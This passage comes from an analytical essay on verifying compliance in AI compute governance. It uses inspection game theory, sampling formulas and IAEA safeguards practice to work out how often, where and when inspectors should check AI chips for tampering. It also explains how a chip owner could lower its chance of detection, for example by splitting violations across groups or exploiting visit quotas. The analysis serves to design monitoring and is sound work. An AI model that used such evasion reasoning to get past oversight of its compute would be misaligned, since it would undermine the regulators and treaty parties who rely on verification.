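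Inspections could cost far more than 1 if each one meant shutting down part of a data centre. At a cost of 100, an inspector who could not commit would face tampering a quarter of the time and lose 125 on average, while one who committed to inspecting 10% of the time would lose 10. At a cost of 450, an inspection would cost more than the 400 it saves by catching a violation, so an inspector without commitment would never check and the owner would always tamper. An inspector committed to the 10% rate would pay 45 on average and avoid a loss of 500, so an inspection programme can be worthwhile even when each inspection costs more than it saves by catching a violation.

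Commitment also makes penalties useful again. If an owner caught tampering loses 9,900, the committed inspector can cut its inspection rate from 10% to 1% and the owner will still comply. Alternatively, it can keep the rate at 10% and have a wide margin for error in its estimate of the owner's gain from tampering.

### What makes the commitment believable?

A chip inspector, like the tram company, needs to do more than announce its inspection odds, because the chips' owner may expect it to inspect less once everyone complies.

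One remedy is a funded mandate. The law requires the inspectorate to inspect at a stated rate and gives it several years' money that it can spend only on inspections. Inspections still cost the taxpayer the same amount, but the inspectorate no longer gains by skipping one. In the formula for the tampering rate, this is like reducing c to nearly zero for the body that decides whether to inspect. The main weakness is that the legislature or group of states supplying the money may cut it if years of clean results make the programme look unnecessary.

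Owners will also judge the inspectorate by what it does. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that does not know whether its inspector has the capacity to do the job, and infers this from whether audits happen. Suppose an inspector announces a 12% chance of an inspection each month. The owner is 90% confident that this is true, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the inspectorate is short of staff and manages only 2%. The owner's overall estimate is 11%, just enough to deter it from tampering. After a year with no inspection, the owner should put the chance that the inspectorate is fully staffed at only 71%, and its estimate falls to 9.1%, which is no longer enough to deter it.

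Even an honest inspector will sometimes leave an owner uninspected for a whole year. If the true chance of inspection is 12% a month, this happens 22% of the time. Under random inspection, an honest inspector can therefore look like one who has stopped trying. With a fixed appointment, the owner can see at once if nobody turns up. This may help explain a result in *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) that an inspector who cannot commit gets the most compliance from inspections on predictable dates, while one who can commit does better with random ones.

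A random draw that owners can check afterwards would remove much of the doubt. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" with verifiable odds, and suggests that a treaty could fix an overall inspection frequency and use a public device for the draw. Cryptographers have since built suitable devices called randomness beacons, which publish a new random number at scheduled times. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) uses a beacon called drand, and requires that any replacement produce numbers that nobody can predict before the scheduled time and anyone can verify afterwards. Ethereum's built-in random numbers fail this test because the last participants to contribute in each round can bias the result.

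A beacon alone is not quite enough for surprise inspections, because the owner would see the result when the inspector does. The inspector could solve this by adding a secret number of its own.

1. Before the month begins, the inspector publishes the inspection rate, the list of sites and the formula for the draw. It also chooses a long secret number and publishes a hash of it, so that it cannot change the number later.
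2. The beacon publishes its random number at the scheduled time.
3. The inspector combines the two numbers using the formula, and visits the sites that come up.
4. When the month is over, the inspector reveals its secret number. Owners check it against the hash and repeat the draw themselves.

The owner cannot predict an inspection without the secret number, and the inspector cannot influence the draw because it fixed that number before the beacon's number existed. If the inspector skips a visit, or makes one the draw did not call for, everyone finds out at the end of the month. A corrupt inspector could still tip off the owner between the draw and the visit.

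Rival states might not trust an outside randomness beacon. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) describes a draw to which every party contributes. For a 10% inspection rate, two states could each seal a digit from 0 to 9, reveal both, and hold an inspection if the sum ends in 0. As long as one state picks its digit at random, the chance of an inspection is one in ten whatever the other picks. The state that reveals second can work out the result beforehand and refuse to reveal its digit, so the treaty would need to require an inspection after any refusal. Both states also learn the result as soon as the digits are revealed, which gives the inspected state some time to prepare.

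### Do the inspectors want to find anything?

A verifiable draw can prove that inspectors went where they should have, but not that they looked carefully. How carefully they look depends on what they stand to gain, which may differ from what the government or treaty body wants.

Von Stengel's leadership result requires the inspector to prefer compliance to tampering at the threshold inspection rate. This condition is easily met in the running example, but it fails in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' game, where the inspector collects a fine. At the threshold of two-thirds, that inspector's average payoff is −⅔ if the owner complies and 0 if the owner tampers. If it could commit to any rate, it would choose one just below two-thirds, so that the owner would keep tampering and it could keep collecting fines. An inspectorate funded by fines should therefore not set its own inspection rate.

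Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, find a related problem with private auditors of AI companies. In their model, auditors choose between careful and careless auditing. Careful auditing costs 1 unit more per company and catches unsafe development 60% of the time, while careless auditing never does. Companies can develop AI faster by neglecting safety, but must slow down if an auditor catches them. The government cannot tell the two kinds of auditor apart, but the companies can, and some behave safely only when their auditor is careful.

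In the simulations, paying auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they caught had almost no effect, and larger bounties did not help. An auditor who invested in careful work scared companies into behaving safely, which left no one to catch and no bounty to cover the extra cost. So auditors learned to be careless, and companies went on being unsafe.

Bounties can work if owners cannot see how careful the auditor is. If an auditor earns a bounty b for each catch and both sides choose at the same time, the tampering rate is c/b, so a larger bounty means less tampering. But a chip owner sees the inspectors at work in its own data centre and would probably learn how thorough they are, so Bova et al.'s assumption seems closer to the truth. They also point out that an auditor paid for catches has a motive to exaggerate or invent them.

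Paying every auditor worked in the model, as long as auditors had to return the money if the government later discovered an unsafe company they had missed. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of careful work. If that cost is 1 and the payment is 1.2, a careful auditor keeps 0.2, while a careless one attracts unsafe companies and ends up with nothing. This scheme rewards auditors for deterring unsafe companies, which bounties fail to do.

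Some auditors remained careless, and the improvement was smaller with about 10 AI companies than with 50. This is a concern for governed chips if a few large firms own most of them. Bova et al. also compared private auditors with a government regulator that had the same detection rate. The regulator deterred more unsafe behaviour, but it also slowed companies down when society would have preferred them to take the risk. That disadvantage matters less for chips when a law or treaty already defines the prohibited uses, so the model gives no strong reason to prefer private inspectors in that case.

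The scheme also needs someone to discover what the auditors missed. Suppose owners tamper whenever their auditor is careless, and the government uncovers a missed violation with probability r. A careless auditor keeps its payment with probability 1 − r, so careful work pays only if the payment exceeds 1/r times its extra cost. The payment must be more than twice that cost if the government finds half of the misses, and more than ten times if it finds a tenth. A second team could re-examine some of the chips the auditors passed. The government could also plant a few altered chips among those awaiting inspection and withhold payment from auditors who overlooked them, which would test the auditors even if every owner complied.

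## How many chips must be checked, and where?

Once an inspector has chosen a detection probability, they must work out how many chips to sample at random. The sample size depends mostly on how many chips have been tampered with.

### The size of the sample

Suppose an owner has tampered with r of its N governed chips, and the inspector examines n of the N chips, chosen at random. Assume for now that examining a tampered chip always reveals the tampering.

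It is easiest to start with the chance that the inspector misses everything. The first tampered chip stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, the inspector's n choices all fall among the other N − 1 chips, so the second tampered chip stays out with probability 1 − n/(N − 1). This continues down to the last one, which stays out with probability 1 − n/(N − r + 1). The chance of finding at least one tampered chip is therefore

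p = 1 − (1 − n/N)(1 − n/(N − 1)) … (1 − n/(N − r + 1)).

When r is small compared with N, these factors are nearly equal, so

p ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^r.

Solving for n gives the sample that a given detection probability requires:

n ≈ N(1 − (1 − p)^(1/r)).

The IAEA (2022) gives the same formula for nuclear inspections in its *Safeguards Glossary*. For an owner with 100,000 chips, the approximate sample sizes are as follows.

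| Tampered chips | 10% chance of detection | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 70 | 230 |
| 100 | 105 | 690 | 2,280 |
| 10 | 1,050 | 6,700 | 20,570 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 90,000 |

In the running example, where the deterrence threshold is a 10% chance of detection, checking eleven of 100,000 chips would be enough to deter an owner from tampering with 1,000 of them, provided the inspector makes those checks within the time the owner needs to profit. A 90% chance of detection would take about 22 times as many checks.

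The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips that have been tampered with, rather than the total number of chips. If 1% have been tampered with, about 230 checks give a 90% chance of detection whether the owner has 100,000 chips or ten million. But if the owner of ten million chips has tampered with only 1,000, the inspector needs about 23,000 checks for the same chance.

### When a check misses the tampering

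An inspector can pick a tampered chip and still pass it. The IAEA calls the chance of picking a defective item the selection probability and the chance of recognising the defect the identification probability. A detection needs both. If a check recognises a tampered chip with probability d, then each tampered chip has a chance of dn/N of giving the owner away, and the formulas become

p ≈ 1 − (1 − dn/N)^r and n ≈ (N/d)(1 − (1 − p)^(1/r)).

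Halving d therefore doubles the required sample. With 100 tampered chips among 100,000, a 90% chance of detection takes about 2,280 checks if a check always recognises a tampered chip, and about 4,550 if it does so half the time. When few chips are tampered with, even checking every chip can fall short of 90%. If only ten are tampered with and each check has a 20% chance of recognising one, examining all 100,000 gives an 89% chance of detection.

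These formulas assume that each check succeeds or fails independently. As with repeated inspections, checking more chips does not help if the inspectors' method cannot reveal the alteration. Inspectors would do better to add a different kind of examination.

Some alterations can be found only by taking the chip apart. In *TPAD*, Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015) consider chips that a manufacturer has secretly altered, and testers who destroy each chip they examine. They calculate that in a batch of 100,000 with 50 altered chips, the testers must destroy 8% of the batch for a 99% chance of finding one. In a batch of 10,000 with five altered chips, the same proportion, they must destroy 58%. The formula above gives slightly higher figures, 9% and 60%. Destroying a few new chips is thus a reasonable way to look for a backdoor that the factory has put in all of them, but a very expensive way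 to look for one that it has put in only a handful.

### The smallest violation that matters

The number of checks an inspector needs is almost inversely proportional to the size of the violation they want to catch. Looking for 100 tampered chips instead of 1,000 takes about ten times as many checks, but raising the detection probability from 90% to 99% only doubles the number.

Shavit assumes that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners ship them to a central site. At that rate, if 1,000 of 100,000 chips had been tampered with, one inspector would need about three months to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If only ten had been tampered with, the same chance would require 21 inspectors working for a year.

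Deterrence can require far fewer checks, because a smaller violation usually brings a smaller gain. Suppose each tampered chip is worth g to the owner, and the loss L from being caught is the same however many altered chips the inspector finds. Examining a share g/(g + L) of the chips then deters the owner from tampering with one chip. It also deters every larger violation, because the risk of detection rises enough with each additional tampered chip to offset the larger gain.

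If the $100 million gain in the running example comes from tampering with 1,000 chips, each chip is worth $100,000. With a loss of $900 million, the inspector needs to check only 12 of the 100,000 chips to deter a violation of any size. This also eases the problem of marginal deterrence. Deterring the owner from tampering with 10,000 chips for a gain of $1 billion requires at least a 53% chance of detection, and the same 12 checks give a 70% chance.

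This result depends on a severe penalty for altering even one chip. If the loss is proportional to the number of tampered chips, the deterrence threshold is the same for small and large violations, and the small ones again require the largest samples. A few chips might also be worth far more to an owner than their proportional share of a large cluster's value. An inspector who wants to catch violations or reassure other governments also cannot rely on the owner's weighing of gains and losses. In any of these cases, someone has to decide the smallest violation worth looking for.

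For nuclear material, the IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. These amounts include an allowance for material lost in manufacturing. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further processing, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

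To find r, the agency divides the significant quantity by the amount in each item and rounds up. According to the IAEA booklet of 1983, a fuel assembly from a common type of power reactor normally contains at most half a significant quantity of plutonium, so the smallest violation that matters would involve about two assemblies. In a pond of 1,000 such assemblies, the agency would have to measure 684 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of two dummies.

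These quantities were partly a political choice. The booklet says that nobody can deduce the agency's detection goals from physical or technical axioms, and that losing track of one significant quantity might have serious consequences in one country and hardly any in another. At a few large fuel plants, the agency set a goal of up to five significant quantities, partly because its measurements were not accurate enough for a stricter one. Chips are easier to measure because an inspector can count them exactly.

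### A significant quantity of chips

For chips, the closest counterpart would be the number needed to do something a rule is meant to prevent. That number depends on how long the chips run, since 1,000 chips can do as much in one month as 100 can in ten months.

Shavit's proposal of 2023 works this way. It starts from the number of operations in a prohibited training run and divides by what one chip can do in the time available. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind announced in 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which 19 H100 accelerators could perform in a year. Shavit then calculates how many chips an inspector must examine each year for a 90% chance of catching such a run within 30 days of its end. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, the results are:

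| Training run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 19 | 13,300 |
| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 314 | 771 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion parameters | 4,030 | 60 |

The figures assume that chips run at full speed and that each saves a fingerprint of its work about once every ten days.

Using fewer chips for longer does little to help an owner evade detection, because each chip stays at risk through more rounds of inspection. If an inspector draws 230 chips out of 100,000 every month, using 1,000 chips for one month and using 100 chips for ten months both give about a 90% chance of detection. In Shavit's version of the calculation, stretching the run out lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time is no better for the owner, because it leaves evidence on more of them.

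If a rule permits runs of up to H operations, a fingerprint from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, since the owner could have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least 2H operations. An inspector who wants to catch smaller excesses has to set H lower.

Shavit also estimated the worldwide workload. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 checks a year. That would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten put the stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips in 2026, about twice as many as Shavit assumed, which would double the number of checks and inspectors if nothing else in the estimate changed.

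But the largest AI projects have grown too. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as running thousands of high-end chips for several months, and report that frontier development was already near hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. For a stock of 20.2 million chips, one round of inspections would need roughly the following numbers of checks.

| Smallest violation that matters | 10% chance of detection | 90% chance |
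|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 21 | 465 |
| 10,000 chips | 213 | 4,650 |
| 1,000 chips | 2,130 | 46,500 |

An agency about the size of the IAEA could complete even the largest of these rounds once a year. A monthly round of 46,500 checks would take more than 550 inspectors at Shavit's rate.

The appropriate row is likely to change over time. As chips get faster and training methods improve, an owner needs fewer chips to reach a given capability, so an inspector who wants to prevent that capability has to look for smaller and smaller violations. If the number of chips needed halved every year and the total stock stayed the same, the sample would have to be 32 times as large after five years. For this reason, Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can enforce a fixed limit indefinitely. They see its role as overseeing the most advanced systems while people prepare defences against what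 those systems can do.

### The violation that is hardest to find

So far, we have assumed that a chip has either been tampered with or not. But an owner can also choose how much to alter each chip, and the IAEA's method of calculating detection probability accounts for that kind of choice.

*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Inspectors first sort items into groups, or strata, with similar contents. They then suppose that someone takes one significant quantity from a group, in equal shares from r items. If r is small, inspectors are unlikely to select one of those items, but an almost empty container is easy to recognise. If r is large, they will probably select several, but each is only slightly short, and the difference may pass as a measurement error. The IAEA raises an alarm only when a reading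 differs from the declared amount by more than three times the instrument's typical error. It calculates the detection probability for many values of r and reports the lowest.

In a similar calculation for chips, an owner might want to hide as much computing as 1,000 chips can do. The owner could take over 1,000 chips completely or falsify a small part of the records of many more. With invented recognition probabilities, 230 quick checks among 100,000 chips would give these results.

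| Chips altered | Share of each chip's work hidden | Chance that a check recognises it | Overall chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 95% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 21% |

An inspector who considered only the first row would report a detection probability of 89%, when a clever owner faces only 21%.

The inspector can remedy this by adding a few very thorough checks. In the last row, every chip is altered, so any chip the inspector picks will be an altered one. If a thorough examination recognises the slight alteration half the time, ten such examinations raise the chance of detection to 99.9%. The IAEA likewise divides its samples between quick methods, which catch items with most of their contents missing, and precise methods, which catch small shortfalls.

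The agency's targets have become more varied since the 1980s, when it aimed for a detection probability of 90–95%. The 2022 glossary lists three common levels for choosing a sample: low (20%), medium (50%) and high (90%). According to the glossary, the detection probability achieved may be lower than the chosen level, because inspectors do not always recognise the defects they sample. These levels are not universal targets. The agency now draws up a separate approach for each state, which can set a target probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period.

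If 100 of 100,000 chips had been tampered with, the three levels would require about 220, 690 and 2,280 checks. The low level would be enough to deter tampering in the running example, but a government that wanted reassurance would have reason to ask for the high one.

### Dividing the checks between sites

An owner with several data centres can choose where to tamper. Suppose one site has 80,000 chips and another has 20,000, and the inspector has 230 checks to divide between them. If each site gets 115 checks, the chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered chips is 99.7% at the small site but only 76% at the large one, so the owner would tamper at the large one. If the inspector instead makes 184 checks at the large site and 46 at the small one, every chip has the same chance of being examined, and the detection probability is 90% at both.

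Checking the same share of chips at each site is no longer best if tampering is harder to recognise at one of them. If a check of a tampered chip at the small site reveals the tampering only half the time, chips there need twice the chance of selection. The inspector should then make about 153 checks at the large site and 77 at the small one, which gives a detection probability of about 85% at each. The owner also gains nothing by splitting the tampering between the two sites.

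Data centres keep chips in servers, and an inspector who has opened a server may find it convenient to examine every chip inside. This can greatly reduce the chance of detecting tampering. Suppose each server holds eight chips and the inspector examines all 232 chips in 29 servers. If the owner has scattered 1,000 tampered chips across 1,000 servers, the detection probability is still 90%. But if the owner has concentrated them in 125 servers, it falls to 25%, because the inspector has made only 29 independent draws. To keep the probability at 90% in that case, the inspector has to visit about 230 servers, but needs to examine only one chip in each.

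When groups of items differ, a violator can lower the chance of detection by splitting a violation across them. Bevill and colleagues show this for an enrichment plant, using synthetic figures that they consider representative. The plant has 700 cylinders of depleted uranium, 500 of enriched uranium and 600 of natural uranium. If someone takes a significant quantity from a single group, the chance of detection is lowest for natural uranium, at 13.2%. Taking about 80% of it from the enriched group and 20% from the depleted group lowers the chance to 11.2%.

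The split works because each enriched cylinder contains 60 kg of uranium-235. Anyone who takes all 75 kg from this group has to tamper with at least two cylinders, while someone who takes 59.8 kg needs only one and can take the rest from the depleted group. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have an 8.8% chance of picking the one that was tampered with. The depleted group adds another 2.6%.

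This plan uses no natural uranium, although that was the weakest group on its own. An inspector who responded to the 13.2% figure by measuring more natural uranium would not have made the split any riskier. In another example, with four groups of plutonium items, splitting lowers the detection probability from 90.8% to 84.6%.

In 1983, the IAEA thought that combining small diversions from many plants would be unattractive to a state, because many operators and their staff would have to work together. It also thought that guarding against such schemes would take a politically unacceptable number of inspections. The first argument may be weaker for chips, because one company can run many data centres and may be able to change the software in all of them from one office.

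A government could also make several firms contribute chips to the same secret project. Suppose ten firms have 100,000 chips each, and each supplies 100 tampered ones. An inspector who examines 230 chips at one firm has a 21% chance of catching it, and examining 230 at each of the ten raises the chance of catching at least one firm to 90%. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one and sampling from their combined stock. This takes more checks in total, so it is most practical for very large training runs.

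### The weakest route

The same reasoning applies to different ways of breaking a rule. An owner might alter chips physically, exploit a flaw in their firmware, misreport what the chips were computing, or use chips the inspector does not know about. Since the owner will choose the method least likely to be detected, Baker and colleagues take the whole system's detection probability to be roughly that of its weakest part.

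Suppose the chance of detection is 90% for physical tampering, 40% for a firmware attack and 15% for using hidden chips. The overall chance is then 15%, because the owner can choose the route least likely to be detected. Examining ten times as many chips for broken seals would not change that figure, but a modest improvement in the search for hidden chips would raise it. If hidden chips are much more expensive or slower to obtain, however, the owner may accept a higher risk of detection on another route.

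Baker and colleagues also warn that small violations on several routes can add up to a large one. They suggest leaving a margin, for example by looking on each of two routes for violations half as large as the smallest that matters overall. If that threshold is 1,000 chips, an owner who divides 1,000 between the two routes must use at least 500 on one of them. The margin requires more checks, because a 90% chance of finding at least one tampered chip among 100,000 takes about 460 checks when 500 have been tampered with, compared with about 230 when 1,000 have.

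### Chips missing from the register

An inspector can draw chips at random only from a list. If a selected chip has disappeared, the owner will be unable to produce it, and the inspector has found a violation. But a chip that was never registered cannot be selected, however large the sample is.

There could be many such chips when an agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had located the facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large and visible facilities. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Many of the unknown owners may have nothing to hide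 and would register their chips if an agreement required it.

Other methods have to find the rest. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. By Shavit's figures, 10,000 H100s running at full speed could train the projected model with 1 trillion parameters in about five months. A hidden site just below that limit could therefore carry out a training run that 60 random checks a year would probably catch at a registered site.

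Inspectors can close part of the gap at sites they already visit. As well as asking to see chips listed in the register, they can pick chips from the racks and check whether the register lists them. The sampling formula also works in this direction, with r as the number of unregistered chips on the premises. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss finding undeclared sites through building permits, sales records, informants and whistleblowers, but note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

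They expect that as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, searching for hidden chips will become unworkable before monitoring known ones does. New chips are easier to manage, because only a few companies can make them and an agreement could track each one from the factory. If that tracking worked, the only unregistered chips would be those that existed when the agreement began, and they would matter less as they aged.

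## When do random visits beat a fixed schedule?

The best timing for inspections depends largely on how long evidence of tampering lasts. A broken seal will still be broken in six months, but an owner might load unauthorised firmware, use the chips for three weeks and then reinstall the approved version, leaving nothing for the next inspector to find.

### When the evidence disappears

Suppose an inspector can discover tampering only in the month it happens. An owner who knows that visits take place in March, June, September and December can then tamper without risk in any of the other eight months, however thorough the visits are.

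In Dresher's 1962 game, the inspector decides each month whether to visit. Von Stengel generalised it to cover owners who plan several violations. The year has T periods, and the inspector has m visits to use. The owner sees each visit, so it always knows how many are left. If the owner tampers in a month without a visit, it gains G, but if the inspector visits that month, the owner loses L = bG and the game ends.

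The simplest case has two months and one visit. Let b be 9, as in the running example. If the inspector comes in the first month, the owner can safely tamper in the second. The inspector therefore has to save the visit for the second month most of the time, but if it always did so, the owner would tamper in the first. In equilibrium, the inspector comes in the first month with probability 1/11. An owner who tampers in the first month expects 10/11 × G − 1/11 × 9G, which is G/11. An owner who waits, and tampers in the second month only if the visit has already happened, also expects G/11.

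Longer games can be solved by working backwards from the last month. Let V(n, m) be the owner's expected gain, as a share of G, when n months and m visits are left. If no visits are left, V is 1, because a single violation is certain to succeed. If there is a visit for every remaining month, V is 0. In between, the inspector comes this month with the probability p that makes tampering now worth the same as waiting:

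(1 − p) − pb = pV(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p)V(n − 1, m).

The left side is the value of tampering now. The right side is the value of waiting, which leaves one month fewer, and one visit fewer if the inspector came. Both sides equal V(n, m). For an owner who plans one violation, von Stengel's solution is

V(T, m) = C(T − 1, m) / [b^m + C(T, 1)b^(m−1) + … + C(T, m)],

where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose m months out of T. With 12 months, three visits and b = 9, this is 165/2,515, or about 6.6%. In the running example, the owner expects to make $6.6 million by looking for a chance to tamper, even though the inspector plays as well as possible.

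| Visits in the year | Owner's expected gain, as a share of G |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 6.6% |
| 4 | 1.4% |
| 6 | 0.02% |

The owner can earn this amount without risk. It complies while visits remain, and tampers only if the inspector makes its third and last visit with at least a month left in the year, which happens in 6.6% of years. To keep that figure low, the inspector has to hold visits back. In 40% of years, it makes no visit before October and then visits in each of the last three months. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to this plan in advance (inspector leadership), the owner complies while visits remain but still tampers once they run out.

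An owner who can earn G every month expects to earn about 20% of G. The inspector's best inspection probabilities are the same however many violations the owner plans. This is useful because an inspector who finds no trace of earlier tampering cannot know whether there was any.

The quota weakens deterrence because the owner can see how many visits are left. If the owner could not see the visits, three visits in randomly chosen months would give every month a 25% chance of inspection, well above the 10% threshold. But an owner usually notices inspectors in its data centre, so the inspector needs a method that works even when the owner can see each visit.

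One such method is to decide each month independently, with a 10% chance of a visit whatever happened in earlier months. Because 10% is the deterrence threshold here, tampering brings the owner nothing on average in any month. The visits also never run out, so the owner gains nothing by waiting. This method takes an average of 1.2 visits a year, less than half the quota of three that left the owner with a profit.

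Random visits make the workload uneven. If the chance of a visit is 10% each month, a site has no visits in 28% of years and four or more in 2.6%. Owners or treaty partners may insist on a yearly limit, which brings back the quota. This does little harm if the limit is high enough. With a limit of three visits, there is a 9% chance that the inspector reaches it before December and the owner can then tamper safely. With a limit of six, the chance is 0.03%, and the average number of visits is still about 1.2 a year.

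An inspectorate with many sites can also keep its workload steady while visiting at random. If it covers 100 sites with different owners, it can choose a new random set of exactly ten each month, which gives each site a 10% chance of a visit. If one firm owned all 100 sites, it could wait for the tenth visit and then tamper until the end of the month. To prevent this, inspectors would have to arrive at all ten sites at the same time. The IAEA carries out simultaneous inspections for a related reason. Without them, one plant could lend nuclear material to another between visits, and inspectors would count it twice.

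### When the evidence lasts

If tampering leaves permanent marks, every later visit can reveal it. The owner then knows that the inspector will eventually find out, and the timing of visits affects only how long that takes. Suppose a thorough check at the end of each year always finds tampering, and the inspector can make one equally reliable visit in between. Holding that visit at mid-year limits the delay to six months, even if the owner knows the date. The mid-year visit reveals tampering done on 1 January, and the December check reveals tampering done just after that visit.

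H. Diamond showed in 1982 that a secret, random date can shorten the average delay, provided the owner must choose when to start without seeing whether the visit has happened. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, give the proof, which has a simple idea behind it. Let the year run from 0 to 1, and let q(s) be the probability density of a visit at time s. Consider an owner who plans to tamper at time s and wonders whether to wait a moment longer, for a time ds. Waiting brings the next check closer by ds. But there is a probability q(s)ds that the visit falls in that moment. The owner will then have escaped it, and can continue until the end of the year, which is 1 − s away. The inspector wants the cost and benefit of waiting to cancel out at every moment, so

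(1 − s)q(s) = 1, or q(s) = 1/(1 − s).

The probability that the visit has happened by time t is therefore ln(1/(1 − t)). This reaches 1 when t = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so the visit always takes place by the middle of August. An owner who starts then has 1/e of a year, or about 0.37 year, until the final check. The owner is indifferent between this date and all earlier ones, so the average delay is also 0.37 year for any earlier start. It is shorter for any later start. Random timing thus cuts the worst average delay from 6 months to 4.4. To choose the date, the inspector draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and visits at time 1 − e^(−u). If u is 0.5, the visit is in late May.

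Individual detection delays can be much longer with a random visit than with a fixed date. If the owner tampers on 1 January, there is a 31% chance that the inspector takes more than six months to find out. If it tampers just before the middle of the year, there is a 69% chance that the visit has already happened, in which case the delay is slightly over six months. If the visit falls in January, tampering that begins in February can continue until the end of December.

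Random timing has a larger proportional advantage when there are more visits. Avenhaus and Krieger's general solution gives the following delays.

| Visits between year-end checks | Worst delay with evenly spaced visits | Worst average delay with the best random timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 2.6 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 1.8 months |
| 11 | 1 month | 0.5 months |

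The figures in the last column assume that the owner cannot react to the visits. If the owner can see them and there is only one, it can either tamper on 1 January or wait for the visit and tamper the next day. If the visit comes at time t on average, the average delays are t and 1 − t respectively, and at least one is half a year or more. A random date therefore cannot beat a scheduled visit at mid-year.

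Avenhaus, drawing on work with Canty, also reports that the inspector's best date is fixed if the owner can observe the visit and random if it cannot. Avenhaus treats an owner that has committed to a starting date as equivalent to one that cannot see the visit. A firm that must start a training run as soon as its new chips arrive might be in this position. Avenhaus and Krieger associate unobservable inspections with instruments and remote surveillance. In a data centre, inspectors might review camera footage from random moments. Remote attestation is less suitable because the owner may notice the request as it passes through the owner's network.

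Independent draws work well for evidence that disappears but are a poor choice here. If they produce one visit a year on average, an owner who tampers on 1 January can expect to go undetected for more than seven months, because over a third of years have no visit before the final check.

Delay in detection also affects deterrence when the gain from tampering grows with time. Suppose an owner earns $100 million from a full year of tampering, earns proportionally less from a shorter period, and pays a penalty when the inspector finds out. With only the year-end check, the penalty must exceed $100 million to deter tampering. Adding a visible mid-year visit lowers this threshold to $50 million, and adding a hidden random visit instead lowers it to $37 million. In the running example, the loss is $900 million, so the year-end check is enough by itself to deter tampering, and the extra visit would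 only help stop it sooner.

The date of the visit can vary if the penalty is large enough. Under Avenhaus's formula, a visible visit backed by a $60 million penalty deters tampering if it takes place between 40% and 60% of the way through the year, from late May to early August. A visit that is less likely to detect tampering should come earlier. If it misses tampering half the time, the best date is the end of April, and the worst average delay before detection is eight months.

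### Matching visits to the evidence and the response window

Much of the evidence in a data centre lasts more than a month but not permanently. For example, an owner may overwrite logs after a few weeks or replace damaged parts at the next upgrade. According to the IAEA's glossary, inspectors' chance of being in a position to detect an event depends on how often they look and how long the evidence lasts.

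Suppose an inspector can make four visits a year on average. It can visit every three months, or it can decide at random each month, with a one-in-three chance of visiting. The owner knows which method the inspector uses and, if the visits are regular, tampers just after one.

| How long the evidence lasts | Detection with a visit every three months | Detection with monthly draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0% | 33% |
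| 2 months | 0% | 56% |
| 4 months | 100% | 80% |
| 6 months | 100% | 91% |

The response window matters in the same way. Suppose it is four months, and the inspector has one visit plus a certain check at the end of the year. If the visit is always in the middle of the year, tampering on 1 January goes undiscovered for six months, two months longer than the window. If the inspector instead tosses a coin to choose between the end of April and the end of August, it has a 50% chance of catching this tampering in time. This works even if the owner can see the visit. An owner who waits until after April to tamper avoids being caught in time only if the inspector came in April, which is also a 50% chance.

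A fixed schedule is good enough when the gap between visits is shorter than both the response window and the time that evidence of tampering lasts. Random timing is better when the inspector cannot visit that often, or when the evidence disappears too quickly for any realistic schedule to catch it.

The gap between visits may need to be very short for large owners. By Shavit's figures, 100,000 H100s could train the projected model with 1 trillion parameters in about 15 days. To arrive before the end of every such run, an inspector would need about 25 regular visits a year. A 10% chance of a visit in each 15-day period would deter tampering in the running example, and would take only 2.5 visits a year on average. But if even one completed run would be intolerable, the inspector needs either the full schedule or continuous monitoring, because random visits at that rate would miss most runs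 by an owner who tampered anyway.

An inspector can combine scheduled and random visits. The inspector could examine the chips thoroughly every three months for broken seals and altered hardware, and make occasional surprise visits to check for unauthorised firmware or forbidden connections between chips. The scheduled visits limit how long physical tampering can continue. The surprise visits create some risk of detection in every week between them, including the weeks right after a scheduled inspection.

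It may be cheaper to make the evidence last longer. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes Marvin Miller's analysis of uranium enrichment plants, which shows how much this can matter. Secret production of highly enriched uranium leaves particles on surfaces near the centrifuges, and after 1995 inspectors began routinely collecting and analysing them. Miller considered this a significant deterrent. But the methods of the time could not detect a plant enriching undeclared uranium to its normal, low level between monthly inspections. Seals and tamper-resistant logs could provide similarly lasting evidence of tampering with chips.

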